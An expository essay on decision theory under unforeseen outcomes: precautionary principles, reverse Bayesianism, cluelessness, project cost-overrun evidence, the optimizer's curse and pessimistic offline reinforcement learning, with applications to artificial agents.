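When a secure rule exists, Grant and Quiggin's strong principle excludes every strategy that is subject to unfavourable surprises. A strategy is subject to them if past experience supports the belief that there are events the agent has not considered that would leave it worse off than the secure rule would. The principle therefore excludes both blind approval and the study, since the study might turn up a hazard that makes the agent refuse, leaving it 1 worse off than refusing at once. Grant and Quiggin find it perverse for a rule about acting cautiously in ignorance to prevent the agent from finding out more.

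Their modified principle allows a strategy that is subject to unfavourable surprises if the agent can add a fallback option. Let $V$ be the strategy's expected payoff in the perceived game, measured from the secure rule's payoff. Let $c_n$ be what the fallback costs when there is no surprise, and $c_s$ the most the agent can lose when there is one. The fallback qualifies if

$$V - c_n > c_s$$

In the example, $V$ is 8 and both costs are 1, so the study qualifies easily. The agent commissions it, intending to approve unless it learns something bad.

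Proposition 1 assumes that the agent is unaware of part of the full game, that a secure rule worth 0 exists, and that past experience supports the existence of unfavourable surprises. Under these assumptions, the strong principle has a higher expected payoff in the full game than the naive rule if and only if the naive rule's true expected payoff is below zero. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows how much the principle assumes. If high damage means a loss of 60, a project known to carry the hazard is worth $10 - 0.2 \times 60 = -2$. The surprise is unfavourable, and an agent with the right experience would correctly conclude that such surprises exist. The strong principle would then make the agent refuse, which has the lowest expected payoff of the three rules. Refusal does better than blind approval only if high damage means a loss of more than 110.

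Proposition 2 compares the two principles. It keeps the assumptions of Proposition 1 and adds that a fallback option exists for some strategy that beats the secure rule in the perceived game. The modified principle then has a higher expected payoff than the strong one if an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not. If $\pi$ is the probability of a surprise, the strategy with the fallback is worth at least

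$$(1 - \pi)(V - c_n) - \pi c_s$$

Because $V - c_n$ is larger than $c_s$, this is positive whenever $\pi$ is below one half, and in the example $\pi$ is 0.4. A probability below one half is sufficient but not necessary. With a study this cheap, the modified principle does better as long as the probability of a surprise is below 7/8.

The modified principle can still do worse than the naive rule. When high damage means a loss of 60, avoiding the hazard reduces the agent's average loss by 0.8, but the study adds a loss of 1, so blind approval does better by 0.2. That is a small loss to accept for protection against one of unknown size, so the modified principle is much easier to defend as a default than outright refusal.

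The advantage of studying first depends on how reliable the study is. In Grant and Quiggin's example, the study always finds the hazard. Suppose instead that high damage costs 200, that the study finds the hazard with probability $q$, and that the agent approves whenever the study finds nothing. Studying first is then worth $12q - 8.2$, so it is better than refusing only if $q$ is above about 68%. The study must also be harmless. A trial of a new drug, for example, can injure its participants. Asking someone who knows more is usually safer, if such a person is available.

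### Why precaution looks like a mistake from the inside

In the agent's own model, blind approval is worth 8, studying first 7 and refusing 0, so both principles appear to make the agent worse off. Grant and Quiggin point out that this is true in general. A precautionary rule removes some of the agent's strategies, and the best of a smaller set can't be better than the best of the whole set. However good the rule is in reality, it never scores higher than the naive rule in the agent's model.

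The case for the rule has to come from somewhere else. Grant and Quiggin suggest treating the rule as advice from a fully informed adviser to someone who can follow it but couldn't understand the whole problem. They call a rule ecologically rational if it would do better in the full game, adapting a term psychologists use for rules of thumb that suit their environment. An agent can sometimes make this comparison itself once it becomes aware of what it had missed.

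The designer of an artificial agent is in a position somewhat like the adviser's. The designer doesn't know every outcome either, but can look at the outcomes of many past projects and ask which rule would have done best. The agent then has to follow that rule even when it estimates that breaking it would be better, because if it could drop the rule whenever it expected a gain, the rule would never change what it does.

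Some economists instead defend the precautionary principle on the grounds that waiting for more information has value. Grant and Quiggin note that a complete risk analysis would already include that value. Their own argument is about outcomes that no analysis includes.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

The best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that it can't guide anyone. Sunstein (2003) writes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that its strongest versions require regulating an activity even without evidence that it is likely to cause significant harm. But regulating and doing nothing both carry risks, so someone who applied the principle consistently would have to reject every option. The health official with the untested vaccine is in this position, since babies may die either way. Sunstein allows in *The Paralyzing Principle* that the principle might do some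 good as a kind of insurance, by drawing attention to neglected problems.

Grant and Quiggin agree that the principle may rule out every option if there is no secure rule, and they say it should be used only when there is one. A secure rule can have bad outcomes, as long as the agent has listed them and given them probabilities. If doctors understand the disease well and the vaccine poorly, withholding the vaccine is secure in this sense, and the principle does give the official an answer. That answer may be a bad one, because the disease may kill far more people than the vaccine would.

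The agent may also be wrong about which option is secure. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of Iceland, which built its first hydropower plant in 1904. Some people at the time thought importing coal was a viable alternative. Coal was then Europe's most common source of energy, and a cautious planner might well have considered it the secure option because everyone had experience with it. The planners knew nothing of coal's effect on the climate, which turned out to be one of the best reasons for choosing hydropower.

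Much of the principle's support comes from disputes in which one party proposes a project and another must approve it. Grant and Quiggin adapt their model to this case by having a developer receive the benefit and pay for any study, while the rest of society bears the damage. If the regulator follows the naive rule, the developer skips the study and collects 10, and society as a whole can expect to lose 7.2. If the regulator refuses every project that comes without a study, the developer gets nothing by skipping it and can expect $0.6 \times 10 - 1 = 5$ by commissioning it. A developer who understands this will pay for the study, and society as a whole can then expect to gain 3.8. Precaution here puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act, and it leads to more investigation.

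### Waiting for the surprise

An agent could instead make no allowance for surprises in advance and revise its beliefs when they happen. Ordinary Bayesian updating lets it use new evidence to rule out possibilities, but not to add them. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, supply a rule for this. They define a state as a full account of which consequence each action would have. With two actions and two consequences, there are four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, while discovering a third action splits each of the original four in two.

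Karni and Vierø assume that the agent maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery. They also assume that the discovery changes neither its attitude to familiar gambles nor its preferences given that one of the old states is true. They then prove that the probabilities of any two old states $s$ and $s'$ must keep the same ratio:

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(s)}{P_{\text{new}}(s')} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(s)}{P_{\text{old}}(s')}$$

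In the construction project, the agent at first assigns a probability of 0.2 to low damage and 0.8 to no damage. Once it learns about the high-damage hazard, these probabilities fall to 0.12 and 0.48, still in the ratio of one to four, and the new states have the remaining 0.4.

The rule doesn't specify what probability the agent should give the new states, or whether those states are good or bad. Karni and Vierø reply that standard Bayesian theory doesn't specify where the prior comes from either. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended Karni and Vierø's theory so that a discovery can also rule out states the agent used to think possible.

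Steele and Stefánsson reject reverse Bayesianism as a general requirement of rationality. One of their examples, from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, involves a fair ten-pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you learn that some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead. If you give Stonehenge a probability of 0.1, the rule keeps the ratio between heads and the lion, so both fall to 0.45. But the coin is still fair, so heads should stay at 0.5 and only the lion should fall, to 0.4. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the old ratio holds only when the discovery is irrelevant to the comparison, and that no general rule determines how beliefs should change when awareness grows.

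Zhu and colleagues give a learning agent a similarly neutral starting point. When their agent lands in a state outside its aware domain, it takes whichever action has the highest average estimated value across the states it already knows. After the episode, it adds the new state to its domain and gives it the average value of the known ones. It also adds a large bonus to actions it hasn't tried there, so it explores optimistically.

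The main result is a bound on regret, which is the total reward that the agent loses over $T$ episodes compared with the best possible policy. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the regret is with high probability at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{H^3SAT} + H^4SA + H^2S\sqrt{T}$$

When $T$ is large, quadrupling the number of episodes only doubles this bound, so the bound on average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. If the agent knows all the states at the start, the same algorithm's bound has only the first two terms, so the third term comes from not knowing them. Zhu and colleagues' claim that their bound matches the best existing ones holds for this algorithm only if $HS$ is no larger than $A$, but most problems have far more states than actions. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the third term is about 14 times the first.

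The agent does not lower its estimates for unfamiliar states, even though under the homeland condition they are probably no better than the average familiar one. Zhu and colleagues use that condition to justify the optimism. An optimistic learner needs starting estimates at least as high as the true values, or it may give up on something good. If new states are no better than average, the average of its optimistic estimates is high enough. Zhu and colleagues show that multiplying this average by any number below 1 can break the guarantee. So an agent can accept that unforeseen outcomes tend to be worse and still have a reason to explore them.

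That reason holds only where mistakes do little harm. In the model every episode restarts from the same familiar state, so a bad discovery can do harm only until the episode ends. The proof also assumes that the agent has some chance of reaching every state from every other, whatever it does. The agent therefore can't reliably avoid new states, and with high probability it discovers all of them within $\sqrt{T}$ episodes, or 1,000 out of a million. The model doesn't cover an agent that a single surprise could destroy, or one that has a secure option.

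### Putting a value on the unlisted

Steele and Stefánsson think that an agent can allow for surprises without a special rule. They let the agent add a "subjective catch-all" to its list of possibilities, an entry for those it suspects it has left out, and give it a probability and a utility like any other entry. The catch-all doesn't cover every possibility the agent has missed, since they doubt that anyone could make sense of such an entry.

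The main example is solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policy-maker might prefer to go ahead under every outcome on the list and still decide against it, because the catch-all, which covers every outcome not on the list, is bad enough to outweigh the rest. This policy-maker is maximising expected utility in the ordinary way.

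For the construction project, suppose the agent gives the catch-all a probability $q$ and expects approval to pay $u$ on average if something unlisted happens. It then values approval at

$$(1 - q) \times 8 + q\,u = 8 - q(8 - u)$$

The amount subtracted on the right acts as an uncertainty penalty. If $q$ is 0.4 and $u$ is −30, the penalty is 15.2 and approval is worth −7.2, the same as in the full game when high damage means a loss of 200. With these figures, precaution no longer looks like a mistake to the agent.

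Grant and Quiggin argue that induction from past surprises doesn't yield well-defined probabilities for unforeseen consequences, so they treat precaution as a rule that limits what the agent may choose before it calculates anything. Karni and Vierø (2016) instead give their agent beliefs about how likely it is to discover unknown consequences, and a utility for consequences it can't yet imagine. Steele and Stefánsson take that utility to express how much the agent likes being surprised, and object that it should also depend on evidence. For example, if the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have mostly been disruptive, a policy-maker can reasonably expect the next ones to be bad.

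They also defend a consistency requirement called Awareness Reflection. If an agent expects only to become more aware, its present degree of belief in anything should equal the average of the degrees of belief it expects to have later. An agent that violates this can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. A similar requirement covers preferences. If an agent predicts that it would turn against a project once it knew more, it should already be against it. For example, if an agent would otherwise value a project at 8, but its valuations of similar projects have fallen by 15 on average after a thorough study, it should value this one at −7 unless it has reason to think this one is different.

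The requirement doesn't specify what the agent should expect, so the agent has to base its expectations on its record of past surprises. If it thinks the chance of a surprise is 0.4, it should refuse the project only if approval would be worth less than −12 on average when a surprise occurs. Having been surprised before, even unpleasantly, is not enough reason to refuse.

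## Are unforeseen consequences usually worse?

An agent that allows for unlisted outcomes has to decide whether to expect good or bad ones. If it has no idea what an outcome is, it arguably has no more reason to expect harm than benefit. In the construction project, the agent would then value approval at 8 on average after a surprise, the same as without one, so the penalty $q(8-u)$ would be zero however likely surprises were.

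### When good and bad cancel out

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) defends this reasoning for some everyday actions, such as stopping to help an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes the timing of the day for the helper, the lady and everyone they pass, and so eventually changes which children people conceive. One of those changes might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking on. Every such story about one option has an equally plausible counterpart about the other, so the agent should give both the same probability, and they cancel out when it compares expected values.

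The effects themselves don't cancel out. Suppose the choice has 10,000 independent long-run effects, each equally likely to make the world better or worse by one unit. Their total will be about 80 units from zero on average, which may be far more than the help was worth, but the agent can't tell whether it will be good or bad. An uncertainty penalty wouldn't change the agent's choice, because both options are equally uncertain and would lose the same amount.

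The argument relies on a principle of indifference: an agent with no more evidence for one possibility than for another should give them equal probability. Without restrictions, this principle contradicts itself. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, dividing the possibilities into red and not red gives red a probability of one half, but dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Unlisted outcomes raise the same problem. Harm gets a probability of one half if the agent divides them into good and bad, but three quarters if it divides them into benefits, injuries, pollution and lost money.

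Some philosophers, including James Lenman, reject indifference reasoning for this reason. Greaves answers that medical statistics depends on similar assumptions, and that the paradox shows only that the principle needs restrictions. Nobody has worked out the right restrictions in general, but Greaves thinks the principle clearly applies to cases with exact counterparts.

Decisions about unfamiliar actions often lack such counterparts. Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out malaria bednets. Saving a child's life also affects the size of the population for decades, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, and there is no obvious way to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness and denies that an agent must give both sides equal probability whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

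Such an agent can be represented by a set of probability distributions, where one action is better under some and the other is better under others. Greaves considers three rules for choosing between the actions. One permits either action, another forbids both, and the third makes it indeterminate whether either is permitted. None of them favours the more cautious action, so an agent facing complex cluelessness needs a further rule, such as maxmin, to justify caution.

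*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, so even the case of the old lady is a problem. DiGiovanni (2026), in a post also titled *Cluelessness*, argues that discovering one new possibility should change what an agent believes about those it still hasn't discovered, which makes an exact balance implausible. A reader replied that the agent could correct its estimates in the direction of the discovery. DiGiovanni answered that discoveries point in several directions and that the overall correction is unclear. He concludes that nobody can justify preferring any action by its total effects on everyone, everywhere. An essay competition on this argument drew 76 entries in August 2026. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the three judges, including DiGiovanni, saw some promise in the winning essays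 but did not significantly change their minds.

Most artificial agents have narrower goals than the good of the whole universe, and their designers usually know something about where the agents will work. That knowledge can give an agent a reason to expect harm.

### A world already arranged

Unforeseen effects are worse on average than foreseen ones because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. If nine of the ten switches on a control panel are set the way people want, a robot that knocks one at random makes things worse nine times out of ten, even if nobody can say what the switches do. The unforeseen effects of a robot's actions are more like that random knock, whereas the robot chose the actions for the sake of their foreseen effects.

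The argument fails if the starting state is bad. If only five of the ten switches are set correctly, flipping one at random is as likely to help as to harm, and if only two are, it helps eight times out of ten. For the same reason, a firefighter in a burning building has less reason than a cleaner to worry about knocking things over.

The expected harm also depends on how much the agent changes. If nine switches are set correctly, knocking five of them does, on average, five times as much damage as knocking one. Uncertainty alone does no damage. A robot watching an unfamiliar film, for example, can't predict the next scene, but watching disturbs nothing. So this argument supports penalising disturbance more directly than penalising uncertainty. It supports an uncertainty penalty only if the actions an agent understands least also tend to disturb the most.

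*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses the argument to explain why doing nothing often seems safe, and turns it into an algorithm. In its main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to add that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so the robot can infer that she wants it to stay that way.

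The algorithm is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It describes what Alice might want by a list of weights $\theta$ on features of the room, such as the number of broken vases. It assumes that she usually, but not always, took the actions that served her wishes best. For each list of weights, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories $\tau$ that would have left the room in its present state $s_0$:

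$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

The robot then looks for the weights that best explain the present state, given a prior over the weights. It maximises a weighted sum of the inferred rewards and the rewards in its instructions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offered a more direct interpretation, in which the robot treats the present state as one that people implicitly chose from all possible states.

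Suppose half of Alice's equally convenient routes across the room would break the vase. If she doesn't care about it, it has a one-in-two chance of surviving one walk and about a one-in-1,000 chance of surviving ten. If she does care, it will almost certainly survive all ten. After one walk, an intact vase is therefore only weak evidence that she cares, but after ten it is strong evidence.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated rooms against two rules, one that penalises any change to the room's features and one that penalises making states unreachable. In one room, a toy train runs along a track. Under the rule against change, the robot immediately breaks the train, because a broken train stays where it is. Under the other rule and the new algorithm, the robot leaves the train alone. In another room, the train stops unless someone replaces its battery. Alice started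 with two spare batteries and one is left. The algorithm infers from the missing battery and the moving train that she wants the train to keep running, so the robot delivers the last battery even when its instructions mention only the door. Both rules treat the delivery as a side effect, so the robot following either one lets the train stop.

The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase's survival was then no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot walked through it. When the researchers made the robot uncertain about where Alice had started, it considered histories in which she could have broken the vase, and it went around the vase.

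Shah and colleagues note that the algorithm would also miss people's preference for oxygen in the atmosphere, because people didn't put it there. The broader argument for caution still applies in this case, because humans evolved to breathe the air as it is and most large changes to it would harm them. It doesn't apply on an uninhabited planet, where no one has arranged the rocks and nothing has adapted to them.

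In the experiments, the robot also had a full description of how each room worked and a hand-written list of features. Without a feature for broken vases, it could not have learned to protect the vase. The algorithm therefore helps with outcomes that a designer knew about but forgot to value, but not with outcomes that nobody thought of.

### Hirschman's Hiding Hand

The best records of how surprises turn out come from large human projects. In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that ignorance often helps such projects. He had studied 11 projects financed by the World Bank, including a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. The mill was supposed to use local bamboo, but soon after it opened, 85% of the bamboo flowered and died. The managers found other supplies, and the mill survived.

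Hirschman thought that planners typically underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to overcome them. If they foresaw only the difficulties, they would never start. He called this the Hiding Hand, as if a hand were hiding the difficulties for the planners' own good. If this pattern is typical, unforeseen difficulties tend to bring larger unforeseen benefits, and an agent that held back because it could not predict the outcome would miss them.

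Flyvbjerg (2016), in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, tested this on 2,062 projects built in 104 countries between 1927 and 2013. He divided each project's actual construction cost by the estimate at the time of the decision to build, and did the same for benefits, measured mostly by use in the first year. The table gives the averages for six of the eight project types.

| Project type | Actual cost ÷ estimate | Actual benefit ÷ estimate |
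|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 |
| Buildings | 1.36 | 0.99 |
| Power plants | 1.36 | 0.94 |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 |
| All eight types | 1.39 | 0.90 |

The benefit ratio was smaller than the cost ratio for every type of project, whereas it would usually be larger if Hirschman were right. At these averages, a railway that planners expected to cost 100 and bring benefits of 150 would cost 140 and bring benefits of 99.

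Most projects had data on only one of the two ratios. For the 327 with both, the averages were 1.53 for costs and 0.89 for benefits. By Flyvbjerg's count, extra benefits did not make up for extra costs in 80% of projects. One exception was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than planned but had 90% more benefits. Hirschman had looked for cases like that, and privately admitted that he wanted to emphasise unexpected successes.

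Hirschman also expected planners to get better at judging risks. Flyvbjerg found no clear trend in cost overruns across 1,271 projects and a slight increase in benefit shortfalls over time across 625. But among the 327 projects with data on both, cost overruns fell by about 0.5% a year.

These ratios show that surprises were bad on average, but not that the projects were mistakes. If planners expected a road's benefits to be worth twice its cost, they would still be worth about one and a half times its cost at the average ratios.

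Three replies appeared in the same journal in 2018. In one, *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, Lepenies (2018) objects to judging a qualitative idea by large-sample statistics. In another, *The Hiding Hand*, Room (2018) concedes that Hirschman argued the point poorly but finds much of value in the wider approach. Neither reply gives an agent a reason to expect good surprises.

Ika (2018) offers contrary evidence in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*. Ika accuses Flyvbjerg of attacking a straw man by ignoring unintended effects, problem-solving and everything that happens after a project's first year of operation. Flyvbjerg had defended using first-year figures, arguing that projects with a poor first year mostly stay below their forecasts. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, it had only 45% of the train passengers forecast for its first year. Ika instead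 sorted 161 World Bank projects by whether they were managed well and whether they succeeded. Badly managed successes, which Ika counts as cases of the Hiding Hand, made up 13% of the projects, while 3.1% were badly managed and failed, and about 84% fell into neither group.

Jenkins and Olasehinde-Williams (2023), in *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, applied a version of Ika's method to 43 dams. They estimated each dam's benefits as the cost of generating the same electricity from fossil fuels over 40 years. Fourteen dams (33%) went well over budget, but their benefits still exceeded their costs, by $11.3 billion in total. Nine (21%) went well over budget and lost a total of $2.3 billion.

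A dam can go over budget and still be worthwhile, even if its benefits are no larger than expected, provided the expected benefits were large enough. Jenkins and Olasehinde-Williams publish figures for each dam, which also allow a count by Flyvbjerg's standard. Of the 23 dams that went more than 10% over budget, only seven exceeded their expected benefits by a larger proportion than their expected costs. Jenkins and Olasehinde-Williams also report a higher average ratio for benefits (1.89) than for costs (1.52), but each average includes only dams that exceeded the corresponding estimate by more than 10%, so dams with disappointing benefits don't lower the benefit average.

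The two sides mostly measure different things. Flyvbjerg compares results with forecasts, and on that question the evidence for bad surprises is much stronger. Ika and the hydropower study assess whether troubled projects were still worthwhile, and many were. An agent could accept both findings by lowering its estimates for unfamiliar projects and still approving those with enough margin.

### What railways can show about artificial agents

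These records are only indirect evidence about outcomes an agent hasn't conceived of. Every planner knew to estimate construction cost and passenger numbers, but they got the amounts wrong. An event that nobody imagined, like the death of the bamboo, shows up in the records only if it changed those amounts. If a dam destroyed a fishery downstream and nobody charged the project for the loss, neither ratio would include it.

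The planners' errors may also have causes that an artificial agent doesn't share. Flyvbjerg attributes bad forecasts partly to optimism and partly to promoters who misrepresent their projects to get them approved. But artificial agents, like governments, tend to choose the options with the highest estimated value, which are disproportionately the ones whose value was overestimated. This can produce disappointing results even if unforeseen events are good as often as bad.

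The records also leave out projects that nobody built. A city that decides against a railway rarely checks whether its roads became more crowded than it expected. Surprises count against acting only if they are worse than the surprises that come from not acting. If planners in Iceland had chosen coal over hydropower, they would have had an unpleasant surprise too, but records of cost overruns on dams would not have included it.

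## Correcting for overestimated values

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one that it has overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when every estimate is right on average. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the agent expects 0.85 on average from an option worth 0. With 30 options, the highest estimate averages about 2, according to a textbook passage that Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

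A reader of Muehlhauser's post gave an example in which one box holds 50 gold coins and has an accurate label. Nine other boxes hold 45 coins each, but each of their labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. When the reader generated these nine labels at random, they ranged from 36 to 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label, 60, gets 45 coins, five fewer than the accurately labelled box holds.

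*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof of the general result. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $v_i$ the agent's estimate of it. Let $k$ be the option the agent picks and $m$ the option that is really best. Then

$$\mu_k - v_k \;\le\; \mu_m - v_m$$

because $k$ has at least as high an estimate as $m$ and at most as high a true value. The right side averages zero, since the estimate for $m$ is right on average. The left side is the agent's surprise after choosing, so on average it can't be positive. It is negative whenever the agent has some chance of picking the wrong option.

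The overestimate shrinks when one option is clearly the best. In a 2007 correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the values are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average (the original paper gave 0.22). If they are three standard deviations apart, it picks the best option 98% of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.07.

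This is the strongest statistical argument for distrusting uncertain options, because it doesn't assume that surprises are bad.

### Shrinking towards the prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy isn't a penalty. They have the agent start with a prior over the options' true values and combine it with each estimate by Bayes' rule. If the prior is a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and an estimate $v$ has noise variance $\sigma^2$, the corrected estimate is

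$$\hat{\mu} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(v - m)$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it moves every estimate towards the prior mean. The noisiest estimates move furthest. The table uses a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. For comparison, the last column shows the original estimate minus an uncertainty penalty, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and uncertainty measured by the noise's standard deviation.

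| Estimate | Noise variance | After shrinkage | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.4 | −0.75 |
| −1.5 | 4 | −0.3 | −2.5 |

An agent choosing between the options estimated at 1.0 and 1.5 would pick the second if it took the estimates at face value. After shrinkage it picks the first, because the higher estimate is so noisy that most of its lead is probably luck. The uncertainty penalty leads to the same choice.

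A Bayes-neutral agent makes this correction automatically. Its corrected estimate is the average true value given everything it has observed, so on average it isn't disappointed when it picks the option with the highest estimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that the agent also chooses better, because that option has the highest expected true value. By the same reasoning, if the prior is right, a further penalty can't improve a single choice on average and may worsen it.

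Often the correction doesn't change the choice. If every estimate is equally noisy and the agent has the same prior for every option, shrinkage and a penalty both leave the options in the same order. The agent should then choose the same option but expect less from it.

### Where shrinkage and a penalty part

Shrinkage raises estimates that are below the prior mean, whereas a penalty can only lower them. Suppose the agent has to choose between the last two options in the table. The estimate of −1.5 is so noisy that it provides little information, and the option is probably closer to the average of 0 than it looks. The estimate of −0.5 is fairly reliable, so that option is probably a little bad. Shrinkage therefore favours the option with the worse and noisier estimate, because its adjusted value is −0.3 and the other option's is −0.4.

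A penalty on the original estimates favours the reliable option whatever $\lambda$ is. If the designer subtracts the penalty after shrinkage instead, the result depends on $\lambda$. The remaining uncertainty then has a standard deviation of 0.89 for the noisy option and 0.45 for the reliable one, so the reliable option ranks first only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.22.

Whether shrinkage and the penalty disagree depends on the prior mean. With the same variances, shrinkage favors the noisy option only if the agent expects options of this kind to be worth more than about −0.17 on average. If the agent expects them to be worth −1, shrinkage values the noisy option at −1.1 and the reliable one at −0.6, so it favors the reliable option, as the penalty does. An option with no data gets the prior mean. An agent with good evidence that unfamiliar options tend to be bad will therefore avoid them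 without a penalty. Without such evidence, the optimizer's curse gives an agent no reason to treat an unknown option as worse than average.

But the agent may have the wrong prior. If its prior variance were 100 instead of 1, it would correct the noisy estimate of 1.5 only to 1.44 and still choose that option over the one worth 1.0, just as it would without the correction. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that ignorance usually makes an agent's prior too wide, so some of the curse remains. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, which lets the agent learn the prior mean partly from the estimates themselves. If most of the options in a group look bad, the agent expects less from the rest. A year later, another paper used hierarchical analysis on a similar problem, as a co-author recalls in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

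An agent can also avoid the bias without a prior by making two independent estimates of each option's value. It uses one set of estimates to choose an option and the other to predict that option's value. The errors in the second set did not influence the choice, so they average out. The drawback is that the agent chooses with only part of its data.

### When errors pass from step to step

In tasks with many steps, an agent can make the same error repeatedly. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates an action's value partly from the highest estimated value in the next state. That highest estimate is probably too high, so the action's estimate becomes too high as well, and the error passes back to earlier steps. Hado van Hasselt's Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, using one to pick the next action and the other to estimate its value.

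A later variant takes the lower of two estimates. As Che (2025) notes in *A Tutorial*, an introduction to the theory of offline learning, this amounts to an uncertainty penalty:

$$\min(q_1, q_2) = \frac{q_1 + q_2}{2} - \frac{|q_1 - q_2|}{2}$$

If the two estimates are 10 and 6, the method uses 6, which is their average of 8 minus half their disagreement.

An online agent that overestimates an action will usually try it and discover the error, but an offline agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't test its estimates. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) identifies two sources of loss for an offline agent. Intrinsic uncertainty arises when the data lack the information needed to find the best policy. Spurious correlation arises when the data contain a poor course of action that happened to go well a few times. A penalty can remove the loss from spurious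 correlation, but no method can remove the loss from intrinsic uncertainty.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the end of the task. Jiang and Xie (2025) give a compact version in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. Let $f_k(s,a)$ be a deliberately low estimate of the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ with $k$ steps left.

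1. Set $f_0$ to zero everywhere, because an agent with no steps left earns nothing more.
2. Go through the dataset. For each record of a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, compute the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} f_{k-1}(s', a')$. This is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action.
3. Fit a function $\hat{f}_k$ that predicts the target from the state and the action, and compute a bound $b_k(s,a)$ on its error.
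4. Subtract the bound, so that $f_k(s,a) = \hat{f}_k(s,a) - b_k(s,a)$.
5. Repeat from line 2 with one more step left. When the agent acts, it takes the action with the highest $f_k$ for the number of steps remaining.

Without line 4, this would be an ordinary method that uses its estimates uncorrected. With high probability, the bound $b_k$ must be at least as large as the difference between the fitted prediction and the prediction that unlimited data would give, for every state and action at once. It therefore measures epistemic uncertainty.

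The bound is easiest to compute when the value of an action is a weighted sum of known features $\phi(s,a)$, such as a patient's age and the dose of a drug. For $n$ records,

$$b(s,a) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \phi(s,a)}$$

where $\Sigma$ summarises which combinations of features the data contain and $\beta$ sets the level of confidence. The penalty is large for combinations that the data rarely include. If each feature just marks one pair of a state and an action, the formula reduces to $\beta/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of times the pair appears in the data.

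Suppose an agent is choosing a two-stage treatment from hospital records, with no discounting. At the second stage, drug A has an estimated value of 5 with an error bound of 0.5, and drug B has 7 with a bound of 4. The low estimates are 4.5 and 3, so the agent would choose A. At the first stage, treatment X brings a reward of 1 and leads to this second stage, so its target is $1 + 4.5 = 5.5$. With a bound of 0.5, X scores 5. Treatment Y ends the illness at once and has an estimated value of 6 with a bound of 0.2, so it scores 5.8 and the agent chooses it. Without penalties, the agent would have valued X at $1 + 7 = 8$, with most of that value coming from drug B, for which the records contain little data.

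### What the penalty guarantees

The guarantee is easiest to see for a single choice. Let $a^*$ be the best option and $\hat{a}$ the one with the highest low estimate. The true value of $\hat{a}$ is at least its low estimate, which is at least the low estimate for $a^*$. The low estimate for $a^*$ is at most $2b(a^*)$ below its true value, because the original estimate may be too low by up to $b(a^*)$ and the agent subtracts another $b(a^*)$. So the agent loses at most $2b(a^*)$, however poor its estimates of the other options are.

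Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 trials of an arm worth 0.5 and four trials of each of 99 arms worth 0.2, with a noise standard deviation of 1 per trial. The highest average among the 99 will typically be about 1.45, so an agent that picks the arm with the highest average will typically pick a bad one and lose 0.3. With $A$ at 100 and $\delta$ at 0.1, Chen and colleagues' penalty for a choice among $A$ options, $\sqrt{2\log(4A/\delta)/N}$, is about 2.04 for an arm with four trials and 0.04 for the arm with 10,000. The pessimistic agent subtracts this penalty from each average and therefore picks the good arm, and the guarantee limits its loss to about 0.08. Shrinkage would also have worked if the agent had known roughly what the 99 arms were worth, which the penalty does not require.

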